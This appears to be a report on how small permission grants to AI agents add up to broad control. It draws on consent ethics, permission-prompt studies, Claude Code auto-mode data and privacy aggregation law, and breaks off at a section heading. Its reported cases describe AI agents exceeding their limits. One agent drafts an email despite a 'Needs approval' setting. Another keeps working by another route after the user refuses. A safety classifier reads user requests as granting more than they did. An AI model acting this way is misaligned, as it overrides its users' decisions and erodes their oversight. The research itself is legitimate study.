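# Consent to cumulative delegation: when many small handovers to AI add up to substantial control

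## Background: how authority passes to an AI in small pieces

Cumulative delegation is all the authority that an AI system holds from one person or organisation at a given time. People seldom hand over that authority all at once. They click "always allow" on a prompt, raise a purchase limit, or never open the settings page. Each of these settles only a small question about a small task. But someone may agree to each handover and find after a year that an AI handles most of their correspondence, their calendar and a fair part of their spending. Whether that person has consented to the total affects who should answer for mistakes and what the makers of these systems should show their users.

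In this report, the *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI acts and whose authority it uses. An *AI agent* is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by sending messages, running code or making payments. A *grant* is one act by which a principal lets an AI do or decide something. A *standing grant* applies to future cases until the principal withdraws it or it expires.

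### A year of small grants

Dana is an invented office worker who starts using an AI assistant in January and makes two standing grants to it every month. By the end of December she has made 24. Six of them matter most:

| Month | Standing grant | Why Dana made it |
|---|---|---|
| January | Sort incoming email | She gets over a hundred messages a day, mostly newsletters |
| February | Send routine replies | She had just approved some forty drafts without changing a word |
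| April | Reschedule meetings | Two colleagues kept moving the same call |
| June | Reorder groceries | She buys nearly the same things every fortnight |
| August | Pay bills under $50 | She had run up two late fees |
| November | Book travel | She takes the same trip every month, and the assistant already had her calendar |

The other eighteen handovers are about as small, such as filing receipts or renewing library loans. She made none of the 24 carelessly, and she would make any one of them again. Each relieved her of a dull task, and she had months of good results to go on when she made the later ones.

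In December an airline cancels one of Dana's flights. The assistant books another a day earlier, moves three meetings that conflict with it and writes to the people affected. It also pays a $45 change fee and holds back that week's groceries. It files the airline's notice in a low-priority folder, along with a rather annoyed reply from a colleague. Every step falls within a permission Dana has given, so the assistant doesn't ask for her approval, and she learns of the new plan when she looks at her calendar. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the new flight may even be the one she would have picked.

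But Dana never decided during the year that an AI should be able to rearrange her week. She answered 24 narrower questions, and nobody asked her the broad one. If someone had asked it in January, she might have refused, agreed with conditions, or agreed happily, and we can't tell which from her 24 replies.

The example resembles products on sale in 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*, Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, can book travel, send emails and make purchases, and it checks with the user only for certain actions. For KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*, two reporters tried an Amazon tool that tracks a product's price and buys the product when the price drops far enough. Using the tool amounts to giving it standing permission to spend money.

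### The forms a grant takes

The narrowest form is the one-off approval, which covers one action and lapses once the AI has taken it. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, offers this choice in its browser extension as "Allow this action" and must then ask again before its next action on the same site. OpenAI's ChatGPT shows a card that describes the proposed action and lets the user decline it or allow it once. ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, requires the user to approve every purchase separately with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

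One-off approvals don't accumulate by themselves, but a single approval can cover many actions. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one high-level task may set off cascades of smaller actions across several services and other AI agents. For example, an agent told to "sort out my trip to Lisbon" might take perhaps thirty actions on the strength of that one approval.

Authority accumulates mainly through standing grants, which vary a lot in *scope*, meaning which actions a grant covers, on which resources, up to what limit, for what purpose and for how long. Infobae's *Cómo usar un agente de IA para comprar sin perder el control* (2026) describes the options when Muse asks for permission. The user can allow the action once, for that task, for that site or always, or can deny it. Choosing "always" instead of "this task" takes one tap and removes every later request of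 the same kind. Google's assistant Gemini has a similar "always allow" option for trusted routine jobs such as adding cereal to a shopping cart. Google advises against using it for payments but does not block it. OpenAI is stricter about trading in financial assets. Its *Connected apps in ChatGPT* states that a saved app permission "is not standing permission to trade", and the company requires a separate confirmation of each transaction.

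Designers have other ways to narrow a standing grant. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for access-control software, lists delegation that applies only under stated conditions, expires at a set time, can be passed on by agents only a fixed number of times, or needs approval from several people. Dana's grants have almost none of these limits. Her permission to pay bills has a ceiling of $50 per bill, but no limit on the number of bills and no end date. Ten $45 bills a month, each under the ceiling, would total $5,400 a year.

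A person can also grant authority by leaving a default unchanged. According to an OpenAI help page, ChatGPT applies the level "Allow low-risk actions" to connected apps unless another setting overrides it. A user who never opens the settings menu has therefore let the assistant take some actions without asking.

Silence can count as consent when both parties know the convention. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient who doesn't protest when a nurse approaches with a syringe has tacitly consented. Some of the philosophers discussed in the entry object to presuming consent where no such convention exists. Software defaults seem closer to that situation, since many users don't know the setting is there. Weingarden (2025), a privacy officer, goes further in *Consent and Consent Theater*. He describes giving notice and then assuming agreement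 from everyone who fails to opt out as forfeiture, in which a person loses a right by not asserting it in time, possibly without knowing they had it.

In the last form, authority passes through habit, and no permission is recorded. Dana asks the AI for hotel suggestions and takes the first one, month after month. She reads its drafts of her more delicate emails and sends them. She keeps what economists call formal authority, the right to decide, but a habit of acceptance can shift real authority, the actual control over what is decided, without changing any setting. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, advise against turning such a habit into an explicit standing permission. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, surveyed another 115, and concluded that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the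 approvals may reflect fatigue. Their respondents also judged each request by the risk of the action and its fit with the task, so a run of approvals for harmless actions is weak evidence of how they would judge the next request.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for AI agents and found two that update their rules from a user's choices to allow or deny, with no way for the user to prevent or reverse the update. They also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude created an email draft without asking them, although they had set its permission for the tool to "Needs approval". When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what went on inside it, but the researchers saw directly that Claude did not ask for approval.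 Creating a draft is a nearly harmless action, but users who count only the approvals they clicked may undercount the actions they have handed over.

### What makes consent valid

Consent is *valid* when it releases someone from a duty they would otherwise owe, such as the duty to keep out of another person's bank account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard conditions from medical ethics, where philosophers have worked them out in most detail. The person must have the capacity to decide, have adequate information and act voluntarily. They also consent to another party's doing something "under a certain description", so a patient who agrees to an examination has not agreed to anything else the doctor might do.

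Dana is a competent adult and nobody pressured her, so her consent seems to meet the conditions of capacity and voluntariness, though this would be less clear if her employer had required the assistant. But as the handovers accumulate, she may not know what she is consenting to, and her consent may then fail the information condition.

*Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty, 2020) distinguishes two views of how much a person must understand for consent to be valid. On the undemanding view, a rudimentary description of the act is enough. The more demanding view also requires understanding the act's purposes, risks and benefits, and the alternatives to it. Dana meets the undemanding standard for all 24 grants, since she knows what permissions like "pay bills under $50" mean. The demanding standard is harder for her to meet because the risks of each grant depend on the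 others already in force. Letting an assistant book travel carries different risks depending on whether it must ask before moving a meeting, but the November prompt did not mention the April grant.

This could happen without anyone hiding anything, even if every prompt were accurate and clearly worded and Dana read each one to the end. *Habituation*, the decline in attention to a prompt that comes with repetition, makes her position worse, but it is a separate problem, because paying more attention wouldn't tell her a fact that isn't on the screen.

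The small size of each grant adds a further difficulty. In medicine, informed consent is required at least for substantial interventions. Ordinary life follows much the same rule, since no one expects a formal disclosure before an assistant reorders oat milk. Each of Dana's grants falls below or near that threshold, but together they exceed it, even though each choice called for very little care.

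### The aggregation problem

The *aggregation problem* is that many minor items can combine into something major that no single item reveals. The legal scholar Daniel Solove made this argument well known for personal data. In delegation, the items are grants of authority, which can combine into control over someone's affairs.

Some of the AI's control comes from simple addition, as with the $45 bills, but some comes from interactions between grants, which are harder to track. Each of Dana's 24 grants gives the AI little control on its own. If these amounts only added up, she could keep a rough tally in her head, but one grant can also weaken a check on another. Sorting email and paying bills are both modest jobs, but an assistant that does both can make a wrong payment and file away the receipt that would have alerted her. Together, the two grants give it more control than the sum of what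 each gives alone, and inspecting either one separately wouldn't reveal this.

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of grants. Two grants make one pair, and 24 grants make 276 (24 × 23 ÷ 2). The last grant of the year adds 23 pairs and the first adds none, though the two prompts may look exactly alike. Most pairs are harmless because the two grants have little to do with each other, as with library loans and groceries. To find the pairs that aren't harmless, Dana would have to consider the grants together, but she only saw them one at a time.

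People have always handed tasks to secretaries, accountants and spouses a piece at a time, and mostly they have been glad of it. Dana may well be better off in December than she was in January. These are good reasons not to treat a large total of handovers as wrong in itself, but they don't show that she agreed to that total.

### Harm, consent and withdrawal

Arguments about cumulative delegation often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the total delegation is harmful, whether the principal consented to it, and whether the principal can take it back.

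Harm depends on results and on what the principal loses, such as practice in making the decisions. If the assistant runs Dana's week better than she did, the combined grants may not have harmed her, even though she never approved them as a whole. Conversely, someone who reads a full list of 24 grants, understands how they interact and signs it has consented about as well as anyone can, but may still lose money on the arrangement.

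Contracts tend to assign responsibility for an AI agent's actions before the philosophical questions about consent are settled. Meta's terms for Muse make the user responsible for every transaction the agent makes on their behalf, according to Infobae. Several banks told KSL that a customer who authorised an AI may have to pay for a charge it made through a misunderstanding. These rules use the customer's authorisation to decide who pays, but leave open whether the customer knew how much authority they had handed over.

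Authority given to an AI agent can be hard to withdraw. Weingarden lists the ability to revoke among the usual requirements of consent, and *Delegation Rights* (2026) holds that a user should be able to end an agent's authority without closing the underlying account. But when Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they could not fully revoke its access to a folder from within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions still had it when reopened. Pausing an agent may not stop all its work either. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* warns users of dots, OpenAI's proactive assistants, that they may need to stop scheduled tasks one by one, along with any work a dot has passed to other OpenAI tools.

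Revoking an AI's authority does not undo what the AI has already done with it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, classes tasks by reversibility. It calls for stricter limits on tasks that cannot be undone, such as emailing an outside recipient or completing a trade, than on reversible ones such as writing a draft. Likewise, disconnecting an app from a dot stops new access, but the dot keeps the information it has already retained. Tom's Guide found that users could not delete its memories individually.

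Dana could switch off her automatic bill payments in a minute. She would then have to find out which bills are due and when, because she hasn't paid a small one herself since August.

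## How small permissions accumulate in practice

Dana is invented, but programmers grant permissions to coding agents every day, and the companies behind the agents can count those grants. Most of the published figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Commands range from listing a folder's contents to erasing the folder, so permission to run them can matter much more than permission to reorder groceries.

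### Five steps from approving to not being asked

Claude Code users can hand over authority in five steps, though they can skip some or go back. With each of the first four steps, they know less about a particular action before the agent takes it. The fifth adds a check but doesn't restore any of that knowledge.

| Step | What the user decides | What the user knows before the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
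| Approve each action | Whether this command may run | The text of the command |
| Click "don't ask again" | Whether commands like this one may run from now on | One example, which was on the screen at the time |
| Write an allow-rule | Which pattern of commands may run | The pattern, but not the commands that will match it |
| Switch prompts off | Whether the agent may work without asking | The task they set |
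| Let an automatic reviewer decide | Whether to rely on a second AI system's judgement | The task, and perhaps the reviewer's general rules |

A user can approve every action without understanding what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains. In 80 of the reports, the user had let actions through automatically. According to the paper, users did this because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

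Allow-rules can be far broader than they look. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run unasked, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five per cent allowed any command at all. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, since a Python program can also delete files. The article doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had allowed almost any command; otherwise, about half of them had. Some of them may well have thought they were permitting a single tool.

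Many users go further than writing rules. Anthropic reports that 62% had clicked "don't ask again" for commands or used the mode that bypasses permissions, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the last step, in which a second AI system, a classifier, replaces the human approver. The classifier doesn't review file reads or edits inside the project folder. For other actions, it receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive justification can't sway the result. A quick first check lets most actions through, and a slower one re-examines the rest. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. A user whose session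 runs smoothly may learn nothing about the individual decisions unless they read the record afterwards.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracked how often people let Claude Code run without any manual approval as they gained experience. According to Blockchain News, about 20% of new users' sessions ran on full auto-approve, and the share passed 40% among users with some 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work the agent does before it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

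The rise in auto-approval looks like a loss of oversight, since more of the agent's actions go ahead without anyone agreeing to them first. But interruptions have also risen, which supports Blockchain News's more favourable reading that experienced users have stopped checking each step in advance and now monitor the work and correct it when needed, much as a manager does when trusting a new employee a little more each month.

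The interruption figures can't show whether experienced users watch more closely, because interrupting partly replaces refusing. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by clicking "no", but a user on auto-approve can stop it only by interrupting. So we would expect more interruptions from experienced users even if they were watching less closely. A better test would count refusals and interruptions together, or measure how many bad actions each group caught. The size of the change is also open to interpretation. Interruptions nearly doubled, but experienced users still left about 91% of turns alone, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the same study by saying that they don't intervene much more often.

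Users who monitor an AI's actions instead of approving them see each action only as it happens or afterwards. They can still fix a badly written paragraph at that point, but it is too late to stop a database from being deleted. Monitoring also requires them to be watching. Anthropic found that the longest Claude Code turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes of uninterrupted work in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January.

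Some of the rise in auto-approval may have little to do with growing trust. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day. People who work that way may have wanted an independent agent from the start. Anthropic offers another explanation in the text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Claude Code asked about everything by default at the time, so some users may have been adjusting the product to a preference they already had.

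### Habituation to prompts

Anthropic's August 2026 figures are the largest body of evidence so far on habituation to AI agents' prompts. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in its earlier article. However, they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for a whole piece of work.

Most commands are harmless, and a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them, so an approval rate of 97% is not alarming in itself. Users reject plans more often, which suggests that they do think when a question seems worth thinking about. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because rejecting a plan is often just a way of asking for changes, and little is lost since the work hasn't begun.

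Anthropic's experiment gets closer to measuring attention. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

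Anthropic then ran the classifier on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers had refused only six of the commands it let through, so 110 commands, about one in ten, got past both.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, but habituation explains only a small part of the failure. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, before they had much time to get used to the prompts. Perhaps they didn't understand the command or assumed that nothing in a study could hurt them. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the vendor randomized the timing of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

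Another reason for caution is that Anthropic commissioned the study and used it to justify a change to its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose work was at risk. The software blogger Willison (2026), commenting on the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmations wear people out but points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed.

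Anthropic also used an AI model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the problem of an artificial setting, but users chose their own modes and may have done different kinds of work in each.

People do much better under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action refused about 60% of these seven. They saw only 18 prompts, written in plain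 language, and more than a third deserved a refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of routine ones. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that approval works better when prompts are few and readable and a larger share of them should be refused.

Another group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action case by case. Their rules and refusals together stopped a smaller share of overreach than the case-by-case group did, by about 20 percentage points, yet they felt just as much in control. Yan could not establish why they approved more, and no real money or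 messages were at stake. Still, someone who chooses "ask" to be cautious has decided very little, and may hand over the authority anyway when the agent asks.

Attention may also decline in more demanding forms of review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote about 22% fewer comments on the code in their last reviews than in their first. Better code would explain both changes, and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality. However, the submissions weren't getting smaller, and general leniency is unlikely because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. It remains unclear how much of the extra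 trust the agents had earned.

### Why people say yes

Click counts don't show why people click, so the study of software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues is a useful complement. Of the 107 people who answered its survey questions about permissions, about a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Slightly under half believed they read requests carefully. People tend to overrate their own diligence, so the true figures are probably worse.

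Many of their reasons for granting access were sensible and showed that they had thought about what the agent could do. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read things than change them. More than 80% were more willing to grant access if it had clear limits or if the agent was working in an isolated environment, where a mistake could do little damage. More than half cited experience with the tool or its maker's reputation.

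People also granted permissions for reasons unrelated to the request. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after noticing that the requests were all alike. A third, with three hours to deliver, read nothing and shipped the result once it worked. In the permission record, an "always allow" chosen after a month of good results looks the same as one chosen because the workday was nearly over.

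One participant refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The participant couldn't tell whether that route was acceptable. People who doubt that a refusal will achieve anything have less reason to read the next prompt. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, many recruited through online communities and professional contacts, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

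### Delegating the decision to grant

An automatic reviewer spares people permission prompts by deciding for them what they have agreed to, and it can get this wrong. Anthropic tested an early version of its classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier let through about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for more than it covered. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history. The classifier also made this mistake when the user had earlier approved a similar action.

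Some researchers propose software that learns each person's preferences and answers permission requests for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. For each piece of personal data in a series of tasks, participants chose whether to share it always, share it once, refuse once or refuse always. They chose "always share" for 56% of requests about entertainment and 22% of those about finance. None gave exactly the access the tasks required, and they shared too much far more often than too little. When they wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time.

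The researchers then built a predictor from two components. An AI language model received a person's earlier decisions and some personal details, such as age range and attitude to privacy. A second program supplied recommendations based on the choices of people with similar answers. On decisions it had not yet seen, the combined predictor matched the participants 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of requests where its confidence was highest. Participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data, so a program that approved every request would have matched them 69% of the time. The predictor also granted about 15% of the requests that participants had chosen never to allow.

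Even a perfectly accurate predictor would share too much, because it is judged against what people chose, and these people shared too much. It would also miss cases where a real prompt would have made someone reconsider. Wu and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and suggest that users may still have to decide the less certain cases.

If Dana adopted such a predictor, she would agree once to let it answer permission requests. Each permission it granted could then add to the total without any further decision from her.

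### Consent to a changed default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans from the following week. For the August change, users who had never chosen a permission mode were to get a notice in the product. Those who had chosen another mode might be asked once whether to switch, and any mode set by an administrator stayed in force.

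By default, commands and edits used to wait for the user's approval, so a user who did nothing authorised very little. Under the new default, doing nothing authorises everything the classifier lets through.

Whether auto mode increases the agent's authority depends on what the user did before. For people who used to bypass permissions, it adds a check. It also suspends the broadest allow-rules until the user switches to another mode. But for someone who read every prompt and refused a few, it removes decisions they were really making. Anthropic concedes its classifier is arguably a step backwards for such careful users.

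Users' silence is better evidence of consent when they get a notice about a setting than when nobody mentions it. A user who reads the notice, knows how to switch back and keeps working has arguably agreed, like the patient who doesn't protest at the nurse's syringe. A user who dismisses the notice unread hasn't agreed, and people who approve 97% of prompts are unlikely to read a notice much more carefully. Oddly, people who once chose a setting may be asked about a change, while people who never chose one are only told about it. The second group has no stated preference to override, but its members are also the least likely to know they had a choice.

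Anthropic defends the change mainly by arguing that the classifier stops more dangerous commands than tired users do. This may well be true, and it is a good reason to offer auto mode. But preventing harm doesn't remove the need for consent, just as a patient still has to agree to treatment when the doctor has better judgement. The argument is also weaker for the October extension. Anthropic notes that its data are specific to Claude Code, whereas the other apps reach people who have never written code and whose agents do quite different things.

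### Does delegation reinforce itself?

So far the pressure to grant more permissions has come from outside the task, from tedious prompts or a new default. Some researchers have proposed that successful delegation also leads to more delegation. When a person hands a task to an AI and gets a good result, the AI seems more reliable and doing the task unaided seems less worth the effort, so the person delegates the next one too. With less practice, they get worse at the task, which makes delegating even more attractive. An assistant that made frequent mistakes would keep its user in practice.

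*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) turns this idea into a mathematical model of how a person's skill, θ(t), and their tendency to delegate, p(t), change together. Skill grows through practice and decays under delegation. The tendency to delegate responds to how well the person has recently performed alone compared with using AI. The model has two stable outcomes, high skill with little delegation and low skill with a lot of it, with an unstable equilibrium between them. Two people who start out nearly alike, but on opposite sides of the boundary between these outcomes, can therefore end up far apart. The result shows that this feedback loop is coherent, but experiments would have to test whether real people behave like the model.

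According to *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026), Lin and Al-Hada present the long-term costs of habitual delegation as hypotheses that experiments and long-running studies have yet to test. We can be fairly confident that successful delegation encourages more delegation, but much less confident that this leads to a lasting loss of control.

Sceptics can argue that this is ordinary, useful offloading, and for many of Dana's grants that seems right. People gave up long division for calculators and paper maps for satellite navigation, and few regret it. Someone who no longer spends effort on groceries may have more left for decisions they care about. These comparisons are less reassuring for a general assistant, which can take over judgement across much of a person's life instead of one well-defined skill. Its failures can also be harder to notice. A driver who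 takes a wrong turn finds out on reaching the wrong town, but a person may never discover that their assistant chose a slightly worse hotel or wrote a slightly colder email.

Recent experiments support the lost-practice part of the loop, at least over short periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports three randomised trials in which people worked with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. According to a summary in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people who had used the assistant for fraction problems later solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had it. The assistant's users also gave up more often. Because people were assigned at random, the assistance probably caused the difference, though losing a tool unexpectedly may discourage people for a while without reducing their skill.

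*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) reviews studies from 2025 that support the same conclusion with weaker evidence. In a study of 666 people, Gerlich found that heavy users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking, but this may be because people who dislike effortful thinking use AI more. Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays and found that those who had relied on an AI did worse when they later wrote without it than those who had never used one.

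There is less evidence that losing skills leads people to delegate more. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* describes a survey in which Subramanya and colleagues questioned knowledge workers at two points in time. Heavier use of generative AI was associated with greater dependence on it, and greater dependence with a feeling of losing skills. The researchers measured only that feeling, not actual skill, and these associations can't show which came first. Neither the survey nor the classroom-style trials followed people as they granted an agent wider permissions.

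How people use AI help probably matters too. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of learning with logic puzzles, distinguishes AI use that preserves the mental work needed for learning from AI use that displaces it. Dana could draft a delicate email herself and ask the assistant to improve it, or she could have the assistant write it and just press "send". Having the assistant write it is quicker, and after enough good drafts she may stop considering writing her own.

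## What privacy theory says about harms that exist only in the aggregate

Privacy scholars studied the aggregation problem long before people could give AI agents access to their email. People disclose personal data much as Dana hands over authority, a little at a time and mostly for sensible reasons, and someone else may later combine the data. Much of this scholarship also applies to delegation, but some doesn't, because granting a permission differs from disclosing a fact.

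### Solove's argument

Much privacy law gives people rights over their data and leaves them to decide, case by case, whether to disclose it. Solove (2012), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, calls this approach privacy self-management and argues that it can't give people meaningful control. Part of his argument is psychological, since research has undermined the approach's assumptions about how people make decisions. The rest is structural and would apply even to someone who read every notice and never got tired.

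The structural argument starts from the fact that many privacy harms arise when someone combines pieces of data that different organisations gathered over time, each of which may be harmless alone. Suppose Dana gives a supermarket her shopping history for discounts, lets a fitness app record her sleep, and asks a travel site for a seat near the toilet. None of the three companies has learned much about her. But a data broker that buys all three records might guess that she is pregnant and sell the guess to companies she has never dealt with.

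When Dana signs up for the discounts, that combination doesn't exist yet, and whether it ever will depends on other people. To weigh the disclosure, she would have to know which data the supermarket will sell, who will buy it, what else the buyer holds and what the buyer can work out from it all. Solove considers this virtually impossible and concludes that the costs and benefits of disclosure are better assessed cumulatively than one transaction at a time. There are also so many organisations collecting data that nobody has time to manage their privacy separately with each.

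"Virtually impossible" is perhaps a little strong, since people also take jobs and get married without knowing how things will turn out, and we don't say that they failed to consent. Dana can also adopt a rule of thumb, such as never giving health data to a shop. But she has much less to go on than she does in most of her other decisions. If a job goes badly, she will find out and can choose the next one more wisely, whereas she may never find out that a company combined her records, so experience won't improve her rule.

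Solove offers no easy solution. A law that forbids people to disclose their data takes away their choice even more directly than a bad consent system does. This is the dilemma in his title. He has since suggested treating most privacy consent as "murky", somewhere between full consent and none.

### What can be inferred from harmless data

The argument works only if combinations of data are revealing. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, tested this on about 58,000 American volunteers who shared their Facebook Likes. They reduced the table of who liked what to a short list of numbers for each person, then fitted a statistical model that predicted personal traits from those numbers. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model could tell which was which 88% of the time. The figure was 95% for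 a Black and a white American, and 85% for a Democrat and a Republican.

Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay group. The model relied instead on many hints that each revealed almost nothing, such as liking Britney Spears. A user who avoided disclosing his sexuality could therefore still have revealed it through unrelated choices.

These percentages make the model look more powerful than it was. Telling two people apart is easier than picking out a small minority in a whole population, where even a good model wrongly flags many people. The model's limits are only partly reassuring, because people can also suffer when a company labels them wrongly.

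Kosinski and his colleagues needed data on thousands of people to fit their model, a requirement that language models have largely removed. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave several language models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for each user's home town, age, income and other personal details. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got about 85% of these right at the first guess, for roughly a hundredth of what human investigators would cost. Someone who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", for example, probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left lane. Human readers of the profiles supplied the answer key, so the 85% measures agreement with careful people, who may have been wrong.

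Many of those users wrote their comments before any software could read them this way, so the comments became more revealing without the users doing anything. Even if Dana could learn who will hold her data, she would also have to predict what their tools will be able to do with it.

### The mosaic theory in American courts

American courts have had to decide whether a series of lawful acts can add up to an unlawful one. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and police generally need a warrant to search. It doesn't bind private companies or AI assistants. Courts used to examine each step of an investigation separately, and they found no search unless at least one step was a search by itself. Under the *mosaic theory*, they consider the steps together. *A Shattered Looking Glass*, a law review article, describes the theory as the view that people can reasonably expect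 privacy in a quantity of information even when they can't expect it in the individual pieces.

A federal appeals court adopted the mosaic theory in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). Police had used a GPS device to follow a suspect's car for four weeks. A passer-by might have seen any one of his trips, but the court reasoned that nobody would have seen them all, and that the trips revealed far more together than separately. In the court's example, an observer learns little from a woman's visit to a gynaecologist, but learns more if she goes to a baby shop a few weeks later. The legal blog post *New Law Review Article* traces the idea to earlier disputes under the Freedom of Information Act, in which the government used it to resist requests for information.

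The case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012). The Court decided it on the narrow ground that the police had physically trespassed on the car. But five Justices, in separate opinions, also accepted that tracking someone for so long intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority applied similar reasoning to phone company records that had logged a robbery suspect's rough location about 101 times a day. It held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, and left open whether police could obtain a shorter period without a warrant. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* reads the decision as a new version of the theory, in which the kind of information the police obtain matters.

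Tokson (2020) reports in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* that lower courts then divided over whether to apply the theory at all. He illustrates the theory by contrasting tracking a car for three months, which might require a warrant, with tracking it for three minutes, which might not. Most people would probably agree about both cases, but the periods in between are harder to judge.

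Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, accepted that the theory responds to legitimate concerns but argued that it would force courts to answer many new questions, and that technology changes too fast for them to keep up. Courts would have to decide how many days of tracking are too many, whether pictures from a traffic camera count towards the same mosaic as phone records, and whether the count starts again if the police stop for a week. Kerr preferred that courts keep judging each step separately and adapt to new technology within that method. Ostrander (2011), in *The Mosaic Theory and Fourth Amendment Law*, also thought the theory inconsistent with precedent and preferred to protect privacy by statute. That would greatly weaken the objection about where to draw the line, because a legislature can pick seven days, as it picks a speed limit, without having to show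 that six days are harmless.

Some computer scientists and lawyers replied that the line can be found by experiment. *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), a blog post by one of them, explains that machine learning can help determine whether the mosaic theory has a scientific basis and at what point a mosaic forms. The underlying paper, *When Enough is Enough*, starts from the observation that combining even innocuous data yields insights that no single item does. This is a good answer to the objection that any line would be arbitrary, but it is less helpful as a rule for police officers because the line would move whenever the software improved. A language model may now be able to infer a good deal from a week of data that revealed little to an analyst in 2014.

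Kerr's objection concerns how courts can administer the theory. The harm could still be real, just as heaps of sand exist even though no exact number of grains defines a heap.

### *Chatrie* and the two-hour search

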